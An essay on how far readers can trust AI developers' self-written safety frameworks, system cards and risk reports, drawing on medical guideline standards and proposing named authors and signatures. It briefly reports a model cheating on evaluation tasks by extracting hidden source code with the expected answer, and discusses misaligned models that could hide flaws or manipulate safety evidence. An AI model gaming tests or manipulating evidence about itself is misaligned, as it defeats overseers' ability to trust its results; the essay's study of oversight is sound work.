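# Transparency and external review of AI developers' own safety frameworks and model cards

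## Safety frameworks, model cards and what readers must take on trust

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models. These documents describe which harms the developer worries about, how it tested for them, what it found, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The developer nearly always writes them itself. To decide how far to believe such a document, an outsider can check whether it names its authors, declares interests, cites evidence, explains which sources and tests were included or left out, and has been independently reviewed.

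### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for, which results count as serious, and what the developer will do in response. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) at the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests, control who may bypass the filters, and have testers continually try to get around them.

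A framework applies to all of a developer's models, while a model card comes out with one model and reports its tests, limits and intended uses. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, gives the example of Meta's March 2023 card for its language model LLaMA. The card broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a collection of web pages called CCNet and 4.5% from GitHub, where programmers share code. A system card also covers the product around the model, including its filters and usage rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, includes results on weapons, hacking, automated AI research, child safety and political even-handedness.

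System cards accompany model releases, while Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic makes an argument about the overall danger from its public models, and from any internal models that pose significantly more risk, taking its safeguards into account. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The August 2026 edition is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

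A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic does not call its August report a safety case, but the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is structured like one and rests its conclusion on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely, while experience with adversarially designed training and the training of these particular models each make it somewhat unlikely. None of the four is enough alone to establish "very unlikely", so the inference to Claim 3 depends on their being reasonably independent of one another. A sceptic can see and challenge that inference, which is a good reason to write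 a safety case and not just report scores.

### Where they came from

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight co-authors proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a conference paper of January 2019. They wanted each model to come with a description of its intended uses, its predictable misuses, its performance for different groups of people, and its data. Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, arguing that models often work together and behave differently depending on the system around them.

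Model cards have become common, but many contain little information about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, as of January 2026. All but two had a card. About a quarter had no safety-specific fields, and safety sections often contained only a disclaimer that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested it. The sample includes only models that anyone can download, so the figures should not be generalized to the long system cards of the largest developers.

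Safety frameworks are newer than model cards. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for released models, accountability and updates to the framework itself. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's was among the eight, but the company rewrote its framework two months after the survey.

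### Claude Opus 5.5, from test to publication

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". This matters because, under the company's policy, a model would cross the threshold for automated research if it could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost. AI that doubled the pace of progress would also cross it. How would a reader know that the conclusion is right?

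Readers must first take Anthropic's choice of tests on trust. The company concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders therefore have no earlier list to compare with the tests it eventually reports, and have to trust that it did not choose easy ones.

Anthropic's staff then run their tests, and readers have to trust that they tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out, and readers can't tell which from the score. On the web page that tracks its policy, Anthropic (2026) still acknowledges, in an entry from October 2024, that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company found this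 gap in its own review and made its own judgement that the risk of a large underestimate was low.

METR, an outside organization, also tested Opus 5.5. It worked unpaid, had access to the model for ten business days, and used five tasks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the version that went into the card. METR (2026) states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic writes that external testing produced findings consistent with its own determination on AI research. Both statements can be true, but a reader who skims the card may think METR gave the threshold decision more support than it intended.

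OpenAI set terms like Anthropic's when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR (2026) also had trouble with the measurement, because the model cheated on tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tried in the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

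With these tests generally, someone has to decide what the scores mean. Part of the evidence on Opus 5.5 is a set of internal measures that, by Anthropic's account, do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Outsiders cannot rerun those measures. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an older threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

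Anthropic has written down who drafts and approves its risk reports. In-house experts assess the risks and write the report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, receive the report after that decision. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The Opus 5.5 card relies on this process for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, referring readers to the August risk report that Anthropic published before releasing the model. That report also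 has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment in Claude models.

Anthropic may then remove text from the public version to meet legal obligations or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It says it will disclose each cut and aim to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report, and they could object if the public version misled people. Everyone else must trust the company not to have removed anything that would change their minds.

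An outside reviewer could check that, but Anthropic commits to a full external review only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has been cut so heavily that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust judge the cuts. The trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative.

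Anthropic has invited reviewers without being obliged to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. In a later exercise, METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. METR discloses this in the first paragraph of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

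### Why the wording matters now

These texts have become the record of what developers promised. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a regulator may end up enforcing commitments that the company wrote itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace the foundations of that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the voluntary frameworks. Auditors also judge a company against its own text. Roughly once a year Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but the check does not cover whether the results were good. Customers have the model cards, whose contents vary so much that NTIA thought it hard to compare models meaningfully.

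Frameworks also change, so anyone relying on one needs to know which version is in force and what exceptions its footnotes contain. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The change that drew the most criticism came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the older version had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many readers who had taken the commitment as binding.

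Governments have not built much of an alternative to developers' own disclosures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. It also reports that Anthropic is preparing for its stock-market debut. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

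### The interested author

The developer that writes an AI safety document knows the most about the model and also gains from a favourable assessment. Either problem is manageable alone. A house buyer, for example, can check the seller's claims by hiring a surveyor, who knows more about the house than the buyer but isn't selling it.

A developer can gain by not declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, because the declaration can oblige it to buy expensive safeguards or delay a product. Anthropic made this argument when defending the 2026 rewrite of its safety framework. As Williams and Freund relate it, crossing a higher threshold under the old rules could have meant very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

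Outside readers often can't tell whether a developer is withholding information or lacks it. Meta gave a detailed breakdown of the training data in its first LLaMA card, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources, none of it from Meta's own products. OpenAI openly declined to give the size, training method or data construction of GPT-4, so its readers at least knew that they were missing something. NTIA observed that when a card is merely thin, readers can't know whether an executive decided to leave a subject out or there was little to report about the system.

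A reassuring sentence is good evidence only if a developer with a dangerous model would have been much less likely to publish it. Suppose, for illustration, that developers would describe nine in ten safe models and six in ten dangerous ones as "low risk". The phrase then improves the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 1.5. Admissions of weaknesses are better evidence. For example, Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 card that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without the finished product's extra safeguards, and it is hard to see what the company would gain by making that up.

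The favourable sentences may still be true, and developers have legitimate reasons to write these documents themselves, since they have the data, and to withhold some details. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's assessment by saying that the full account was commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The second reason, which concerns safety, may well be sound, but both reasons favour cutting the text, and outsiders who cannot see it cannot tell how much each one influenced the decision.

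Access to unpublished material can lead reviewers to qualify a developer's findings while still accepting its main conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

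## Five criteria for a trustworthy document

In January 2024 OpenAI published a paper in which it concluded, roughly, that its models did not raise the risk of biological weapons. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, thought the paper was misleading. "Company white papers are not peer-reviewed articles," he wrote on his blog, according to the Axios article *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*.

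Marcus was right about that, but peer review is only one of the things missing from a typical company paper. The five criteria cover more ground:

- Named authors: the document gives the names and roles of the people who wrote it, and of whoever answers for it.
- Declared interests: the authors, and anyone who supplied them with evidence, state what they stand to gain or lose.
- Cited evidence: a reader can trace each important claim to the test, data or publication behind it.
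- Explained selection: the authors describe how they chose their tests and sources, and what they left out and why.
- Independent review: people whose selection, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on pleasing the developer have examined the document, and readers can see what they found.

### Where medicine already applies them

Medicine has faced the same problems. Doctors use clinical practice guidelines to decide how to treat a condition. They can't read every trial behind a guideline, and the specialists who write it may earn their living from the treatments it covers. By 2008 doctors and consumer groups were complaining about weak evidence, opaque methods and conflicts of interest. The US Congress directed the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to draw up standards. The institute published them in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*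 (2011).

By then an international group of researchers, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium, had produced a form for scoring guidelines, the *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), usually called AGREE II. Appraisers rate a guideline from 1 to 7 on each of 23 items. The original AGREE group defined a good guideline partly by the confidence that its developers had dealt adequately with potential biases, and an outsider wants very similar confidence when reading a system card.

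All five criteria have counterparts in AGREE II. Item 4 covers the mix of professions on the panel, and to rate it, appraisers look for each member's name, expertise, institution, location and role. Under item 12, a reader should be able to identify the evidence behind each recommendation, and the panel should say where it relied mainly on its own opinion. Items 7 and 8 cover the selection of evidence. The panel should list the databases it searched, the dates and the search terms in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search, and give its reasons for including or excluding studies. Under item 13, experts from outside the panel should review the guideline before publication, and appraisers look for who those experts were, what they found and what the panel did in response.

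AGREE II appraisers check that the funder did not influence the guideline's content (item 22) and that panel members declared their competing interests and the panel dealt with them (item 23). The Institute of Medicine's committee went much further in its standards, which MAGICapp's *From the 2011 IOM Report* reproduces. Candidates for a panel disclose their interests in writing before selection. Those who join explain how each conflict could affect the work, and sell investments whose value the recommendations could change. People with conflicts may make up only a minority of the panel, the chair should have none, and funders should play no part in writing the guideline. The committee also wanted panels to publish a draft for public comment and keep a written record of why they accepted or rejected each reviewer's points.

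The committee's own report is a decent example. It lists the committee's 17 members and 14 outside reviewers with their employers, so a reader who distrusts drug companies can see that one reviewer is from Johnson & Johnson and another is from Pfizer. It also states that the reviewers did not see the final draft and that nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions, which warns readers not to mistake the reviewers for supporters.

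Medicine has agreed-upon criteria for a trustworthy document, but many guidelines don't meet them all. *Evaluation of the clinical practice guidelines and consensuses on calcium and vitamin D supplementation in healthy children* covers 24 documents, and outside experts had reviewed only five of them before publication.

In library terms, a system card is grey literature, which is material that an organisation publishes itself rather than through a journal or commercial publisher. Charles Darwin University Library calls such material "essentially self-published" and gives the example of a white paper from the government department that employs its authors. Jessica Tyndall of the Flinders University medical library wrote the AACODS checklist for grey literature in 2010, according to Charles Sturt University Library's *Grey Literature*. The letters stand for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity,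 date and significance.

In the University of Queensland Library's *Evaluating information*, readers check who is responsible for the content, whether the method is clear and whether anyone has peer-reviewed the work. SA Health Library's *Grey literature* adds authoritative references, clearly stated limits and detectable bias. Together they cover four of the five criteria more or less directly. They cover interests only indirectly, because the reader has to look for bias without a declaration of interests to start from. That is realistic for documents whose authors never committed to a reporting standard, which until recently was true of every AI safety document.

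### Findings, judgements and commitments

The criteria do different work depending on the sentence, because safety documents mix three kinds of statement.

"The model scored 30%" is a finding. It can be false, or true but misleading because the developer picked an easy test or did not try hard to draw out the model's abilities. "The risk is very low" is a judgement based on findings, and two honest experts could weigh the same findings differently. "We will test every six months" is a commitment, which is neither true nor false when published, and which the developer may later keep, break or rewrite.

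Test results, judgements and commitments are easy to confuse. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers is a judgement, though it reads like a test result. A commitment can also depend on a judgement. Anthropic's promise of external review for some heavily redacted risk reports, for example, depends on its own view of how heavy the redactions are.

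| Criterion | Finding | Judgement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named authors | Some help: there is someone to ask about the test | Strong: readers can weigh expertise and track record | Strong: a known person answers for keeping it |
| Declared interests | Some help: they reveal a motive to test lightly | Strong: they reveal which way the author may lean | Some help: they reveal what keeping it would cost |
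| Cited evidence | Strong: readers can trace the number | Strong: readers can compare conclusion and support | Weak, apart from a record of past promises |
| Explained selection | Strong: readers learn which tests are missing | Strong: readers learn which evidence did not count | Weak |
| Independent review | Outsiders repeat the test | Outsiders challenge the reasoning | Outsiders check conduct afterwards |

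The right-hand column is the more difficult one. A developer can cite many sources in its framework without giving readers any reason to believe it will run the test it has promised for next spring. To judge that, readers need to know whether the developer ran the last test it promised and who will face consequences if it doesn't run the next one.

### Why procedure should count

All of the criteria concern how people produced a document. None of them concerns whether the model is actually safe. So why should they make anyone more confident about the model? The argument goes like this:

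1. Readers cannot check most of the claims for themselves.
2. The author gains if readers believe the favourable ones.
3. If the author has to show how it arrived at its claims, slanting them becomes easier to detect and costs more.
4. So a visible procedure gives readers some reason to trust the claims.

The first premise is true of most of what matters in these documents. Once a model is public, outsiders can rerun a test of how often it refuses dangerous requests, but they can't test an unreleased version or a developer's internal measures. The second premise applies even to honest developers, since a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe still profits when others agree.

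The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a developer publishes its list of tests before running them, it can no longer quietly drop an embarrassing one, because anyone can compare the list with the results. If an author signs a declaration that she has no financial interest and turns out to hold shares, readers can point to a specific false statement instead of vaguely suspecting bias.

A demanding procedure can greatly increase trust. In the earlier invented example, developers called nine in ten safe models and six in ten dangerous ones "low risk", so the phrase raised the odds that a model was safe by a factor of only 1.5. If the procedure made the phrase so hard to defend for a dangerous model that developers used it for only two in ten of those, the factor would rise to 4.5. (Nobody has measured the real numbers.) If developers could complete the procedure and still use the phrase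 for dangerous models just as often, the factor would stay at 1.5 and the procedure would be worthless, however much documentation it produced.

So premise 3 depends on someone checking and on the developer facing serious consequences if caught, and no document can supply either. A developer may also earn some trust by allowing scrutiny voluntarily, since scrutiny is less risky for a company with little to hide. That signal weakens once the law requires every developer to allow scrutiny, but the threat of being caught still deters.

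### Going through the motions

A sceptic will reply that a developer can nominally satisfy every criterion, for example by naming forty authors so that nobody in particular is responsible, or by hiring a friendly reviewer. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants certified outside auditors for AI, worried in 2024 about companies that "just hire the cheapest third-party auditors to check off requirements", as Axios quoted him.

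An example from medicine gives this objection some support. A panel meets the listed criteria for item 22 of AGREE II by naming its funder and stating that the funder did not influence the content, but it could include that statement even if it were false. The manual also prompts appraisers to consider how the panel dealt with the funder's potential influence, though a hurried appraiser may check only for the statement.

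Outside review can be just as weak. Nuckols, Lim and colleagues, in *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable to a Panel*, looked at five guidelines for back, shoulder and wrist disorders. People uninvolved in the writing had reviewed all five before publication, so all five would meet a basic requirement for outside review. But one guideline's reviewers were members of the medical society that produced it, and another's worked in a separate unit of the same parent company. The developers of a third described their review as extensive but gave no details.

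I think the objection rules out using the criteria as a tick-box score, and the AGREE Research Trust, which maintains the instrument, sets no pass mark either. The objection is weaker against the criteria themselves. Nuckols and colleagues could tell a weak review from a stronger one because the developers had disclosed who did the reviews. They could not have done so if the developers had only claimed "external review".

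### Do better procedures give better answers?

The other objection is that everyone might follow the procedure in good faith and still be wrong. Medical researchers have been able to test this by comparing AGREE scores with a separate measure of the quality of a guideline's recommendations.

*Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery?* (Leung, Leong and colleagues, 2021) examined 63 guidelines on keyhole surgery, containing 1,905 statements. For each statement, two reviewers judged whether the evidence supplied by the guideline's authors justified a strong or a weak recommendation, then compared their answer with the authors' own. In the median guideline, the two answers differed on a third of the statements. The guideline authors tended to make strong recommendations on evidence that supported only weak ones.

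Guidelines that scored higher on "rigour of development", the AGREE II domain that includes search, selection, links to evidence and external review, had fewer of these mismatches. The odds ratio was 0.06 for a move from the bottom of the scale to the top, but hardly any guideline came near either end. The middle half of the rigour scores lay between 0.38 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more realistic rise of a tenth of the scale corresponds to about a quarter lower odds of a mismatch, with a confidence interval from roughly 7% to 37%. The association is also partly circular, because linking recommendations to evidence raises a guideline's rigour score.

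The score for editorial independence, which covers funders and competing interests, made no detectable difference. These may still matter, because Leung and colleagues did not check whether authors had misquoted the cited evidence or left out inconvenient studies. A biased author who cited only the favourable trials could have done very well on this test.

Nuckols and colleagues got more discouraging results. They studied five guidelines, selected from 73 documents, that scored between 0.81 and 0.88 for rigour. A panel of 11 practitioners, in fields from neurosurgery to chiropractic, rated the content. All of them had said beforehand that they favoured guidelines. Depending on the guideline, they judged the recommendations valid for between 6% and 50% of the topics covered, and they considered one guideline invalid overall. The panellists relied on their own knowledge rather than a new literature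 review, so some of their judgements may have been wrong. The study also included no low-scoring guidelines, so it can't show whether less rigorous development would have produced even less valid recommendations.

Watine and Bunting (2008), in *Mass colorectal cancer screening*, found no relation between the methodological quality of guidelines on a test for hidden blood in stool and the validity of their content. Evidence of this kind led researchers to build AGREE-REX, a companion tool for appraising the recommendations themselves. *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines* justifies the tool on the grounds that a high-quality process is necessary but not always sufficient for credible and usable recommendations.

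That seems about right for AI too, though neither Leung's team nor Nuckols's measured what happened to patients. Good procedure mainly protects readers against slant. It protects them much less against honest mistakes, which are easy to make in AI testing. A missing procedure should therefore lower a reader's confidence more than a complete one raises it.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

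An AI developer builds the product, tests it, writes the document and collects the revenue, so its nearest medical counterpart is the drug manufacturer, not the guideline panel, which doesn't sell the drug. The Institute of Medicine committee was wary of manufacturers' evidence even when it had been good enough to win a drug's approval. It warned that trials a manufacturer designs before approval often follow small numbers of unusually young and healthy patients for a short time, and may compare the drug only with a placebo.

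Under the committee's rules on conflicts, a developer couldn't write its own system card, because nearly everyone on the team, including its leader, would have a stake, and the funder would be involved. A developer can declare its interests, but it can't meet the stricter medical standard unless someone else writes the card. Medical guidelines can have conflicts too. Three of the five that Nuckols and colleagues studied were commercial products, and a society of orthopaedic surgeons wrote one of the other two, which covered surgery. Still, those guidelines at least dealt with treatments that many other people had studied.

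This matters for evidence and selection. A guideline panel works largely from published research, so a rival panel can search the same databases and reach its own conclusions. Many rival guidelines existed when the committee reported, and the US government's clearinghouse held nearly 2,700 guidelines in total. For an unreleased AI model, only the developer and the outsiders it invites can produce the evidence, and readers get only one system card.

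The comparison is weakest for commitments. A guideline panel advises doctors and promises little about its own conduct beyond keeping the text up to date, while a safety framework consists largely of promises by the company that wrote it. Still, the committee says panels should word strong recommendations so that others can evaluate compliance, and that standard transfers well. "We will test every six months" meets it, but "we will test as appropriate" does not, because no conduct would count as breaking the promise.

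The medical standard for revision is harder to apply to AI developers. The committee wanted panels to update a guideline when new evidence called for it, and doctors should welcome those updates. A developer may also revise a commitment because it has learned something, but it may instead do so because the commitment has become burdensome, and the medical standards offer no way to tell which reason applies.

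## Named authors and accountable officers

One way to find out why a developer changed a commitment is to ask the person who changed it. Readers could do that after Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, because Holden Karnofsky defended the new version in a long forum post under his own name. Karnofsky, whose main work had been the policy since January 2025, took significant responsibility for the change, said he had pushed for it for about a year, and answered likely objections.

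The policy contains no personal names, so it doesn't identify anyone who could explain its commitments. Karnofsky offered an explanation, but he wrote that his views were his own and not Anthropic's.

### Writing, working and answering

A document's author can be the person who wrote the text, did the work it describes, or answers for it. A novelist does all three, but with a system card, a policy specialist might write the text, fifty engineers might run the tests, and the chief executive might approve the release. The engineers know whether a test was any good, the writer chose how to describe the result, and the chief executive could have stopped the release.

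In medical publishing, the people named as authors have not always done the work. *Understanding Authorship in a Changing World*, from the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA), gives the example of a drug company that sponsors a trial and hires an agency to help write it up. The scientists on the byline haven't done enough to count as authors, and the paper doesn't mention the agency's role. AMWA classes this as unethical ghost authorship.

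The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tries to prevent this by tying the roles together. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have:

1. contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the text, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approved the final version; and
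4. agreed to answer for all of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Under the ICMJE's authorship rules, a chief executive who only approves a risk report would not be an author. Neither would an engineer who ran the tests but never saw the final text, although the ICMJE says people in that position should get the chance to review and approve it. Otherwise a company could keep them off the byline by not showing them the text.

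A byline doesn't show who did what, so some journals also publish a statement of each person's contribution. ICMJE strongly encourages this but concedes that the statements don't settle how much work makes someone an author. People who helped but don't meet all four conditions for authorship are listed in the acknowledgments with their contributions. They should first give written permission, because readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement.

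The authorship rules for large groups would suit an AI developer best. A group may publish under a collective name, but it must identify the members who take credit and responsibility. One of them, the corresponding author, should remain available after publication to respond to criticism.

### What the developers print

The covers of the February and August 2026 risk reports carry a title, a month and Anthropic's web address, but no author. In its policy, Anthropic describes the drafters only as "internal subject matter experts" and identifies the two approvers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, only by office. Readers can easily find out who the chief executive is, but not which experts wrote the section on biological weapons or whether any of them is a biologist.

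Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an accountable author. Williams and Freund trace the post back to the first version of the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives reports of violations. The officer also helps propose changes to the policy and interprets it. That puts a lot of power in one post, and Anthropic has put some checks on it. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer's conduct.

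In October 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name the current officer. Anyone who wants to compare an officer's past judgements with later events must first work out who held the post at the time.

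Anthropic's practice does not show how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sign their documents. METR found in its December 2025 survey that all four have frameworks that address accountability in some form, but a company can assign a duty without naming anyone who holds it. It can also divide the duty among many people. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that account is accurate, an outsider with a question about an xAI safety test would have no obvious person to ask.

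Outside reviewers don't have a settled practice for naming authors either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes put their names to their review of the August report's misalignment section, but the suggested citation for the review of the automated-research section lists only METR as the author.

### What a name is good for

Names let readers judge expertise, look for undeclared interests, and connect one episode with another. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later argued for dropping. It may have been easier for him to give up promises he hadn't made, but he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies, so he was neither new to them nor unattached. Readers couldn't weigh these facts if they didn't know who he was.

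In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish wrote "I think we made the right call" about the cuts to METR's assessment. Readers who know that he used to be the Responsible Scaling Officer can ask whether he would have accepted the same cuts in that job.

A person writing under their own name may also admit things that a company wouldn't. Karnofsky described enormous pressure under the old policy to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted the pressure gone. His account is more informative than a general statement about incentives because he felt the pressure himself.

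Names would also help readers notice disagreement. If a scientist signed the biology section in February but not in August, somebody would ask why. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report, and senior people had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Readers learned about the dispute from Claude's review in the same report.

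### What a name can cost

The August report is 186 pages long, by thezvi's count, and covers weapons, misalignment and the automation of research. Hardly anyone is competent to answer for all of that. A long list of names could also suggest that everyone on it agrees with every sentence, even though some may have been overruled.

Naming the people who write about the filters against biological weapons would also create a safety problem, because they know how the filters work and an attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate them. The privacy exception in Anthropic's rules on redaction seems reasonable for these staff.

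The company might also use a named author as a scapegoat. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on conversations that outside contractors had with its models while providing human feedback. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. The February risk report missed the problem because it didn't cover the contractors' platforms.

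If one scientist had signed the biology section of that report, she would have been easy to blame, even though other people had built the setting and outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Only Anthropic could fix the software, change the vendors or compensate anyone harmed. Legal liability should therefore rest mainly with the company, and a signature shouldn't shift it to a junior employee.

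These are good reasons not to name everyone involved in the document, but they apply much less to senior approvers, who chose a public role and can delay a release.

### A contribution list and a signature

A developer could combine the two medical practices. It would publish a list of who contributed to each section, with job titles in place of names for staff at risk, and give the withheld names to the board or an outside reviewer. One or two senior officers would sign a statement that they had read the document, believed it was accurate and had disclosed any serious internal disagreement.

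These measures would have improved the August report by requiring its signatories to disclose the dispute over the misalignment rating, ideally with each side's reasons. The author list would also have shown whether the people who wrote February's biology section were now assessing their own omission. Neither measure would have revealed the missing filters in February, since an officer can sincerely sign a report that omits something nobody has thought of.

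The arrangement would require little change at Anthropic, because its policy already specifies who approves risk reports. Anthropic also set some precedent for open dissent in 2025, when it published a separate review by an internal team with its pilot risk report. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer must pass internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic doesn't promise to publish it. Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and since early 2026 they have been able to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. These routes protect dissenters, but readers of the report may never learn what they said.

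A signature matters only if the signatory faces consequences for a false statement. Investors already get that kind of signature. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it believed, though with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold for automated research. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction.

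Company leaders are much less accountable for an AI risk report than for a prospectus. US securities law requires a company's chief executive, its senior finance officers and most of its directors to sign the filing that contains a prospectus, and investors can sue them personally if it is materially misleading. A risk report has no comparable signature on its cover, even though it concerns everyone a dangerous model might harm.

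Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts his name to major safety decisions. On 30 November he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model, in a signed essay of more than 4,000 words, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He can choose which decisions to explain in an essay, but if he signed every risk report, he would also have to take responsibility for the uncomfortable findings.

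### When the model helps write the report

ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People must take responsibility for anything an AI system contributes. They should also disclose its help with writing in the acknowledgments, and its use in collecting or analysing data in the methods section.

That works for a paper about heart disease, but in an AI safety document the system may be assessing itself or a closely related model, so its mistakes may be what the document is meant to investigate. A model with a hidden flaw could fail to recognise the same flaw in another model, or conceal it. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, and it calls for very high standards of evidence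 at that stage. The warning is part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, but it applies to the threshold that the company declared met in November.

The August report discloses two substantial uses of Claude. After discovering the missing filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had typed. According to The Next Web, Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

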